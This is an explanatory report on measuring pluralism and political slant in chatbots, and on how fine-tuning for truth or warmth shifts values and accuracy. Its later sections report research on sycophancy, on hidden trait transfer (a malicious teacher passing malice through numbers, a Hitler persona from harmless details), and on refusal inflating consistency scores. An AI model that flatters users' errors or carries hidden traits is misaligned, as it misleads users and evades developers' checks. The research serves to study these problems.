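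Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, set out what would count as success for each aim. For Overton pluralism they use two measures:

coverage = (views in the answer that people really hold) / (all views that people hold)

validity = (views in the answer that people really hold) / (all views in the answer).

If people hold five views and an answer presents six, four of them real, its coverage is 80% (four of the five views people hold) and its validity is 67% (four of the six views it presents). Scoring answers on coverage alone would reward a model for inventing opinions.

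A model that changes its answers on request isn't necessarily steerable in the intended sense. Suppose 60% of a religious group oppose a policy. If a model opposes it 40% of the time by default and 95% of the time when told to answer as a member, it has learned a stereotype of the group, and its answers have moved from 20 points below the group's actual figure to 35 points above it.

One common measure of distributional pluralism is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's percentages and the population's. Wu and Bodhwani show how this can hide errors. In one invented population with two equally large groups, 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall figure of 50% right. A low score on this measure can also hide a missing view. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers and a model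 gives them 70%, 30% and 0%, the score is only 0.1, but the model never expresses the view of one person in ten.

### Recent benchmarks

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked about 1,200 Americans to rate how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views. The researchers grouped the participants by opinion and measured coverage as the share of groups whose ratings passed a threshold. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1, with DeepSeek V3 the highest, so a typical answer represented fewer than half of the groups well.

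Covering many views is different from appearing neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a proposal for organising such tests, reports a moderate negative correlation between *Overton* scores, which measure coverage of views, and ratings of political neutrality. An answer can seem neutral because it contains very little. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views once they have information about the user's beliefs. Training may help. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to teach a single small model to present several views without combining the outputs of other models.

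*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) rewards nearly the opposite of steerability. It uses about 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from controversial sections of Wikipedia. In one pair, one prompt tells the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other tells it to explain why it believes they are a necessary part of development. A model scores 100 if it keeps the same position both times and 0 if it completely reverses itself. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19.

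Refusing both prompts counts as perfect consistency, so Claude Haiku 3.5 got the top score of 69 partly because it refused 30% of prompts. Sonnet 4 refused only 7%. A low score isn't clearly a fault, because a model may reasonably treat "explain why you believe" as a request to argue a case. Benchmarks can't settle whether a chatbot should have stable values of its own or help argue any reasonable side, so the developer has to decide.

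### Equal approval

Stray proposes equal approval as a test of neutrality that doesn't require a list of views. Surveyors ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the best answer has the highest level of approval that all sides can reach together.

Suppose 90% of one side and 30% of the other approve of answer X, while 60% of the first side and 58% of the second approve of answer Y. If the sides are equally large, X averages 60% and Y averages 59%, so a developer who maximised average approval would choose X. Under equal approval she would choose Y, because the gap between the sides is 2 points instead of 60 and 58% of the less satisfied side approves instead of 30%. If the side that likes X made up nine tenths of the population, X's average would rise to 84%, but Y would still be the more neutral answer. The test also requires approval to be as high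 as possible, because an answer that only 5% of each side accepted would have no gap but would be useless.

Stray considered a simpler test, that talking to a chatbot shouldn't change anyone's vote, but rejected it because people sometimes ought to change their minds. A model trained to leave votes unchanged would have to hide good arguments or even lie. In a 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues, conversations with chatbots moved people slightly towards Joe Biden. Stray therefore doesn't treat this shift alone as proof of bias. Whether the chatbots were biased depends on whether people heard better arguments or a one-sided selection.

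Someone still has to decide what the sides are. Many disputes have more than two, and a small, stubborn group can lower the highest approval that all sides can reach. Equal approval also gives a side of a thousand people the same influence as a side of a million. That is reasonable for judging whether an answer describes both sides fairly, but it would be a strange way to decide a policy.

### Community Notes

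The social network X uses a related method on a large scale. Its users write notes adding context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and a program works out which ones to display. In the published formula,

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i_u is how generous rater u is. The rater's outlook is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, so their product is large when the two match. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's general helpfulness, and X displays the note if i_n is high enough. The program estimates all these numbers together from who rated what, without anyone labelling users as left or right. It penalises large values of i_n more heavily than large values of f_n, so it tends to attribute a rating to shared outlook when that can explain it.

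We can apply the formula to answers X and Y by counting approval as 1 and disapproval as 0, setting μ to 0.3 and i_u to 0, giving the two sides outlooks of +1 and −1, and ignoring the penalties. X then has a helpfulness of 0.30 and a slant of 0.30, since these values give 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9 for one side and 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3 for the other. Y has a helpfulness of 0.29 and a slant of 0.01.

If nine tenths of the raters came from the side that likes X, counting votes would put X far ahead of Y, by 84% to 60%. The formula scores the two almost equally because it cancels the advantage of having more supporters among the raters. Unlike Stray's test, it doesn't choose Y, because it only removes the effect of slant and doesn't penalize an answer for being slanted.

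A developer could train a reward model the same way and use only i_n as the reward. This would require many ratings from each labeller and a record of who gave each one, which most preference datasets don't have. It would also share a weakness of Community Notes, which is that people with opposite outlooks can agree on something false.

### Whose values count

Each of these methods can count only the people and questions in its data. In *Research shows AI datasets have human values blind spots* (The Next Web, 2025), Ike Obi, a doctoral student at Purdue University, describes his team's study of three open-source preference datasets. The team listed seven groups of values, labelled part of the data by hand and trained a model to label the rest. The most common groups were "wisdom and knowledge" and "information seeking", and the rarest was the group covering justice, human rights and animal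 rights.

Leading American AI companies had used these datasets, though Obi notes that they may have since stopped. The counts probably reflect what people ask chatbots, and people ask how to book a flight more often than they ask about justice. The counts also don't show which views the examples favor. But a reward model trained on few examples about justice has to extrapolate from its other examples, and its developers may not notice what it has inferred.

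People who agree that more voices should count still disagree about how to weight them. The simplest proposal is to weight by population, so that everyone has an equal say, but it doesn't specify which population. An American survey seems suitable for questions about the federal minimum wage, but the same chatbot also answers people in India. Giving every group equal weight doesn't solve this because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, splitting the supporters of one view into two groups would double their influence.

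Gordon and colleagues argue for giving more weight to the people affected. Women and Black people are frequent targets of online harassment, so they might get more seats on a jury that judges harassment. The argument is most convincing when a harm falls on a few people and everyone else barely notices it. It is harder to apply to the minimum wage, which affects workers, employers and customers. Workers who would lose their jobs have the most at stake, but whether there would be many of them is a disputed factual question.

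Others would weight views by the quality of the reasons behind them. In 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the better educated, but education hardly reduced partisan error in the surveys of fact and opinion, which gives his idea little support. A milder version is to discount only views that rest on a factual mistake, such as opposition to a $15 minimum wage from someone who thinks the minimum wage is already $15. The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls go further by giving a random sample of citizens balanced briefings and time to talk before asking what they think. Both approaches improve the facts behind people's judgements without grading their values. However, the people who write the briefings could mislead participants through their choice of what to include.

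### Measuring political slant

The best-known recent test of chatbots' politics comes from The Washington Post. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put more than two dozen political questions to six models and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. To check consistency, the newspaper asked every question five times and had another model sort the answers, which agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases. Business Today gives the full shares for four of the models:

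| Model | Only left-leaning | Both | Only right-leaning | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% | 77 points |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% | 43 points |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 7 points |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% | 7 points |

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only the left-leaning side in 70% of its answers and Arya did so in 50%, although the right-wing site Gab says it built Arya on conservative principles. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google couldn't reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that people rarely use Claude this way and that Claude normally has more room for context. Thirty words is very little room, but Gemini's answers usually included both sides.

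The questions came from *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, an earlier study at Stanford and Dartmouth that allowed longer answers. The study asked 10,000 Americans whether the answers seemed slanted. Schaul reports that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. This seems at odds with Sharma's finding that labellers prefer answers that agree with them. Perhaps the findings differ because people judge a political essay differently from a reply to something they have just said. Stanford Graduate School of Business adds that telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less biased and better.

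In February and March 2026, researchers in Denmark asked several models to respond to statements from the quizzes that match Danish voters with candidates. They placed the responses on an economic scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports their conclusion that chatbots are biased and that people shouldn't use them for political advice.

The companies' own evaluations are more favourable. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A model graded the replies from 0 to 1 for five faults, including presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully and inflaming the user. The worst older model scored 0.138, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than its predecessors'.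 Angry liberal prompts distorted the answers more than angry conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. But most of ChatGPT's responses have nothing to do with politics, and if one in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as requests for essays defending each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model helped equally well with both requests in a pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude ran with its usual standing instructions, which include advice on even-handedness, while Gemini and GPT-5 ran without any standing instructions.

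GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgement of individual pairs 92% of the time, which eases the concern about using a model to grade its own answers. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 and Claude differed over some pairs in which one reply was pleasant and neutral but ignored the request. GPT-5 sometimes called these pairs even-handed.

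### Why the results differ

These tests involved different models and measured different things. Anthropic tested whether a model will help either side when asked, and the newspaper tested what a model says when nobody has requested a side. A model that helps both sides equally well may still favour one when nobody has requested a side. Low scores on OpenAI's scale can also be compatible with large shares in the newspaper's table, because OpenAI combined five faults, two of which (refusing and dismissing the user's view) were rare.

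How balanced a model appears depends on how its answers are summarised. Nearly three quarters of Grok's answers in the newspaper's test were one-sided, but they leaned left almost as often as right. Subtracting the left-leaning share from the right-leaning share makes Grok look exactly as balanced as Gemini, which nearly always presented both sides. The two therefore look the same to someone studying a model's average influence over many topics, even though Gemini is far more balanced for someone who asks a single question.

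Every test also has to choose a midpoint. The newspaper counted arguments, the Danish team used positions in a quiz, and the Stanford and Dartmouth researchers used readers' impressions. A position that looks moderate in Denmark may look left-wing in Texas. Measuring a lean doesn't show what caused it. The cause could be the web text, the labellers, deliberate tuning or even training for truthfulness.

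### False balance

A developer who tries to remove every measured slant from a model will make its answers to factual questions worse. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined articles about global warming that leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. In just over half, reporters gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although climate scientists largely agreed that human activity was contributing. Together, the articles misled readers about the evidence, even if each was fair to the people it quoted.

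The newspaper's method could encourage the same mistake in chatbots. If a grader marks "humans are causing most of the current warming" as a left-leaning argument, a model can improve its score by adding a doubtful argument from the other side. The Decoder similarly objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. Those two conflicts are different problems, because human rights are a value commitment, even if most people share it.

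Equal approval has the same weakness. Suppose 95% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans would call it fair to answer that no fraud changed the result of the 2020 election, while 60% of each party would call "views differ" fair. The test favours "views differ", which tells the reader less and falsely implies that the evidence is evenly balanced.

Developers should separate factual claims from value judgements before balancing opposing views. For a question about raising the minimum wage to $15, the developer would first check the answer's claims about the current rate, jobs and poverty. People on each side would then judge whether the answer describes their moral reasons fairly. An answer that gets the current rate wrong should fail, even if both sides approve of it equally.

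Balance can mislead about values too. In the newspaper's test, only Gemini's answer included an argument for using the American military to conquer territory for resources, which was that it could strengthen the economy. A student preparing for a debate might want that argument, but someone who only asked whether conquest was a good idea could conclude that the public is evenly split. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. That would mean stating how many people hold a value judgement and how strong the evidence is for a factual claim.

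## How training on facts shifts values, and training on values shifts facts

Even if a developer sorts every claim correctly and uses one set of labels to reward accuracy and another to train on value judgements, the resulting model can still mix the two. It answers both kinds of question with the same parameters, so training intended to change one kind of answer can change the other.

### Reward models trained on truth

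Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether rewarding true statements affects how a model scores political ones. They started with Pythia language models of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each as a reward model on four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions
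- FEVER, which contains facts from Wikipedia about particular people, places and things
- SciQ, a set of science questions
- 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini had written

Each training pair contained a true answer and a false one, and training raised the score of the true one. The team also searched the datasets for political content and removed what they found, about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others. Only a few of these items had any political leaning, such as a science question with the answer that human actions caused recent global warming.

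The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. For example, one left-leaning statement was that investing in clean energy would create jobs, and its right-leaning counterpart was that clean energy subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money.

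The team trained models of three sizes on each of four datasets, running each of the twelve combinations five times on different samples of the data. In 11 of the 12, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left.

The truth-trained models leaned left only slightly, scoring right-leaning statements 0.050 lower than left-leaning ones in a regression that controlled for differences between models and topics. The gap, calculated the same way, was 0.516 for three ordinary reward models that other developers had trained on standard preference datasets. Under the usual formula for reward models, a gap of 0.050 means favouring the left-leaning statement about 51% of the time, and a gap of 0.516 about 63%. Truth training therefore seems to have had a much weaker effect than ordinary preference training, but the comparison is rough because the two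 groups had different base models and training methods, and some reward models spread their scores more widely than others.

Adding the regression's coefficient for each topic to these overall figures gives the gap on that topic. A negative gap means that left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Trained on truth | Ordinary reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.232 | −0.669 |
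| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 | −0.538 |
| Renewable energy | −0.111 | −0.860 |
| Climate change | −0.066 | −1.371 |
| Minimum wage | −0.014 | −0.599 |
| Taxation | +0.031 | +0.125 |
| Death penalty | +0.151 | −0.483 |

On taxation, both kinds of reward model scored right-leaning statements higher. On the minimum wage, the models trained on truth scored the two sides almost the same, while the ordinary ones scored left-leaning statements clearly higher.

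### Why truth training might produce a political lean

Many of the political statements contain factual claims. Whether clean energy creates jobs is a factual question, so a model that had learned to recognise truth might reasonably prefer whichever side had better evidence. Fulay and colleagues didn't separate these claims from the value judgements around them. But if better evidence explained most of the lean, one would expect a large gap on climate change, and the models trained on truth had a much larger gap on labour unions. (Small models may know too little climate science for this to settle the matter.)

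Style is another possible explanation. If false answers in the training data contained more words like "not", and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model could give both lower scores without learning anything about truth or politics. To test this, the team trained a very simple program that uses only sequences of one to three words. On the truths and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini had written, it showed a political lean like that of the larger models, so style may explain that result. On the other three datasets, its lean was not clearly related to theirs. Crude differences in wording are therefore an unlikely explanation for those results, but the program couldn't have detected subtler differences, such as a confident or academic tone.

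The choice of datasets could also matter. People chose which misconceptions to put in TruthfulQA and which facts to take from Wikipedia, and a list of true facts can favour one side even after the openly political ones are removed. The test statements may also have been uneven. When the team had another model classify them, it rated the left-leaning statements 81% likely to be liberal on average, but the right-leaning ones only 65% likely to be conservative. Some right-leaning statements made a conservative point in language more typical of the left.

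Later research best supports the explanation that the lean comes partly from pretraining. A model might learn from its training text that careful factual writing and left-leaning opinions often appear in the same places. Rewarding factual writing would then also reward left-leaning opinions. Fulay and colleagues mention that models may acquire political knowledge in pretraining, but they didn't test its influence.

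Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. They sampled about 175,000 documents and used language models to classify them. About 4.5% leaned left, 1.8% leaned right, and the rest were neutral or nonpolitical. Left-leaning documents also outnumbered right-leaning ones in the five other datasets they examined. Across eight policy issues, models' positions correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on average. For Pythia the correlation was only 0.66, which could be chance, partly because the model gave so many invalid answers. Even the strong correlations don't show that changing the text would change the models' positions.

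Evidence about pretraining alone is mixed. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that models with only pretraining gave mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though usually milder than those of chatbots. An earlier study that Fulay and colleagues cite found that models were further to the right before fine-tuning.

The best evidence that reward models inherit values comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Those based on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those based on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". Two earlier reward models from a single developer, trained on the same data as each other, showed a similar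 contrast. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version "Love".

The difference shrank early in training and then levelled off. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even that wasn't enough in a further test with Qwen models. Fulay's team used only 4,000 true and false statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so whatever Pythia had learned about politics could easily have survived training on them. But Christian and colleagues measured neither political lean nor the effect of training on truth, so their result makes the pretraining explanation plausible without confirming it.

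An experiment to decide between these explanations would vary one thing at a time:

1. Pretrain several models that differ only in the political mix of their text.
2. Train reward models from each on the truthfulness datasets, with the labels correct, reversed or shuffled at random.
3. Score pairs of value judgements that contain no disputed facts, such as "It is unjust to pay full-time workers less than they need to live on" and "Employers and workers ought to be free to agree on any wage".
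4. Separately, score true and false factual claims that help each side equally often.

If the lean remained with shuffled labels, it would come from the base model rather than from learning about truth. If reversing the labels moved the scores to the right, the models would be connecting some feature of the true answers with left-leaning text. Rewriting all the answers in one style would then show whether that feature was style. If the lean disappeared in the third step but remained in the original statements, that would point to the factual claims in those statements. Nobody seems to have published this full comparison.

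### Narrow training that changes a model's outlook

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to call birds by obsolete nineteenth-century names. When asked about other subjects, the model often answered as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as an important recent invention. They also trained a model on 90 short biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a taste for Wagner. Each detail was harmless and none identified him on its own, but together they led the model to adopt his persona and views.

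A filter that checked these examples one by one would have found no value judgements to remove. The model's inference was also reasonable, since text that uses those bird names usually comes from the nineteenth century. A few old names would probably have much less influence in a large and varied training set than they did when they made up all of the fine-tuning data. Attaching a date to each name might also help, because the model could then learn that the names are old without responding as if it were still the nineteenth century.

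Data with no apparent connection to a trait can sometimes pass it on. In the same year, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" on the numbers. Teacher and student had started as copies of the same model. After fine-tuning, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the teacher was a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code, about 10% of the student's answers were malicious too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

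The effect depends more on a shared starting point than on any hidden message in the numbers. It largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. Cloud's team also proved that if the two start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on the teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher's behaviour, whatever the output is about.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the transfer is fragile. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size is set by the rank. With Qwen2.5-7B, a liking for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64, while a liking for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. When the researchers trained all the model's parameters instead, the effect disappeared.

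The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Without the extra training, Qwen named the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training with Qwen's default system prompt on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, a student named the wolf up to 50.4% of the time when tested with the same prompt, but at most 13.1% of the time when tested without it. When the system prompt called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the rate reached 97.9%.

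The title's claim that the effect is only an artefact of LoRA may be too strong. Cloud's team got some of their strongest results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't publish the details, but *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) states that the service trains all of a model's parameters. If that is right, full fine-tuning can also pass traits on.

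This matters to developers who use a language model to rewrite or label training text, as LawZero may do for its first prototype. If the rewriter shares a base model with the new system, it could pass on some of its own leanings even through text that contains only attributed claims and established facts. Nobody has shown this for political views in a realistic training set, and the results with different base models suggest that choosing a rewriter from another model family is an easy precaution.

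### Warmer models that make more mistakes

Kindness is a value that developers commonly train into chatbots, and Ibrahim and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, making each warmer while preserving the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama, a Mistral model, a Qwen model and GPT-4o.

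The original models answered between 4% and 35% of questions wrongly, depending on the test. These are the average increases after the warmth training:

| Test | Increase in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Popular misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

Across all four tests, warmth training raised the chance of an error by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The article's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average. When the user also expressed sadness, the increase was 11.9 points.

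*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the article, quotes some of the mistakes. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral model apologised for an earlier mix-up that never happened and named John Swinney. The right answer is Alex Salmond, whom Swinney replaced.

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average effect of warmth training only slightly, to 6.99 points. Simply instructing a model to be warm also increased errors, though less consistently. The researchers checked only 50 of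 the rewritten replies by hand, so the rewriting may have introduced factual mistakes, but it is hard to see why those would cause the models to make more errors when the user is sad.

Warmth training barely changed most of the models' scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. The researchers don't know what causes it. Human writers often soften unwelcome facts to be kind, and a model may learn the softening along with the kindness. Labellers may also have rewarded comforting answers over correct ones in earlier training.

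### Agreeing with users' mistakes

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it echoes a user's mistaken views. Ibrahim and colleagues measured sycophancy by adding a false belief to each question, such as asking for the capital of France and suggesting it is London. The false beliefs increased errors in both the original and the warm models, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

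In 2025, OpenAI released to the public a change to GPT-4o's personality that made the chatbot more sycophantic, then withdrew it. But developers have since replaced most of the models in the warmth experiment, so its figures don't show how often the current leading chatbots agree with users' mistakes. Training can also cause the opposite fault, which may be why models in the KaBLE tests so often failed to confirm that a user believed something when the belief was false.

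### Whose claims a model believes

Another study, *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026), followed a single change through the stages of training. It gave models political claims that fact-checkers had already rated, and varied the job of the person who had supposedly posted them, for example from line cook to vice-president of a logistics company.

Fine-tuning with Tülu 3, a publicly available set of training data and methods, made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model slightly more likely to call a claim false if the person who posted it had a lower-status job. The shift was less than one percentage point, but larger than chance or the ordinary drift of training could explain. Meta's own fine-tuning of the same base model caused no such shift, so the choice of later training matters as well as the base model.

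The researchers looked for the cause in OLMo-2 32B, another model that received similar training, by comparing its internal activity for high-status and low-status posters. The model could identify the poster's job equally well before and after training. A low-status job pushed its answer slightly towards "true" before training and slightly towards "false" afterwards. The reversal appeared in the first stage of fine-tuning, when the model learned from example conversations. A similar comparison could show whether Pythia's internal patterns for "true" and "left-leaning" overlap before any training on truth.

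Judging by OLMo-2's final verdicts, the training looks like an improvement. The base model favoured lower-status posters by 0.9 points, while the trained model treated the two groups almost equally. None of the seven commercial models that AlDahoul and Zaki tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, showed more suspicion towards people with lower-status jobs.

Every model family in the study became better at distinguishing true claims from false ones during fine-tuning. Two of them also became more suspicious of lower-status posters, which a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed.

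### Testing the trained model

Separating facts from values in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will keep them separate, so a developer has to test the model itself on both, before and after each stage of training. The factual tests should include questions from users who are upset or mistaken, because warmth reduced accuracy most on those questions. For values, the developer can use matched statements like the pair about wages and report the results by topic, because opposite leans on taxation and labour unions would partly cancel in an average. Scoring accuracy separately, as HelpSteer2 does, makes it easier to see which part of an answer has changed. The tests should also use the same standing instructions as real users' conversations, because these strongly affected the results of the wolf experiment.

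Training a model on a single measure of values can teach it the wrong behaviour. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes training with two rewards, one for using the same tone towards opposing political requests and one for helping equally with both. Models trained only for an even tone learned to hedge and refuse, while those trained only for equal help learned to argue uncritically for whatever position the user requested. Training on both rewards prevented both problems.

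Detecting a small shift takes many questions. A developer would need about 39,000 independent answers from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change in a rate near 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. About 500 from each would be enough for a change the size of the average effect in the warmth study, such as a rise in errors from 20% to 27.4%. Giving both versions the same questions usually reduces these numbers.

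Training a model on facts can justifiably change its political answers. New evidence about jobs, for example, can strengthen or weaken the case for a $15 minimum wage. But that evidence is no reason for a different answer on whether employers and workers ought to be free to agree on any wage. If that answer changes too, the training has probably altered more than the model's knowledge.
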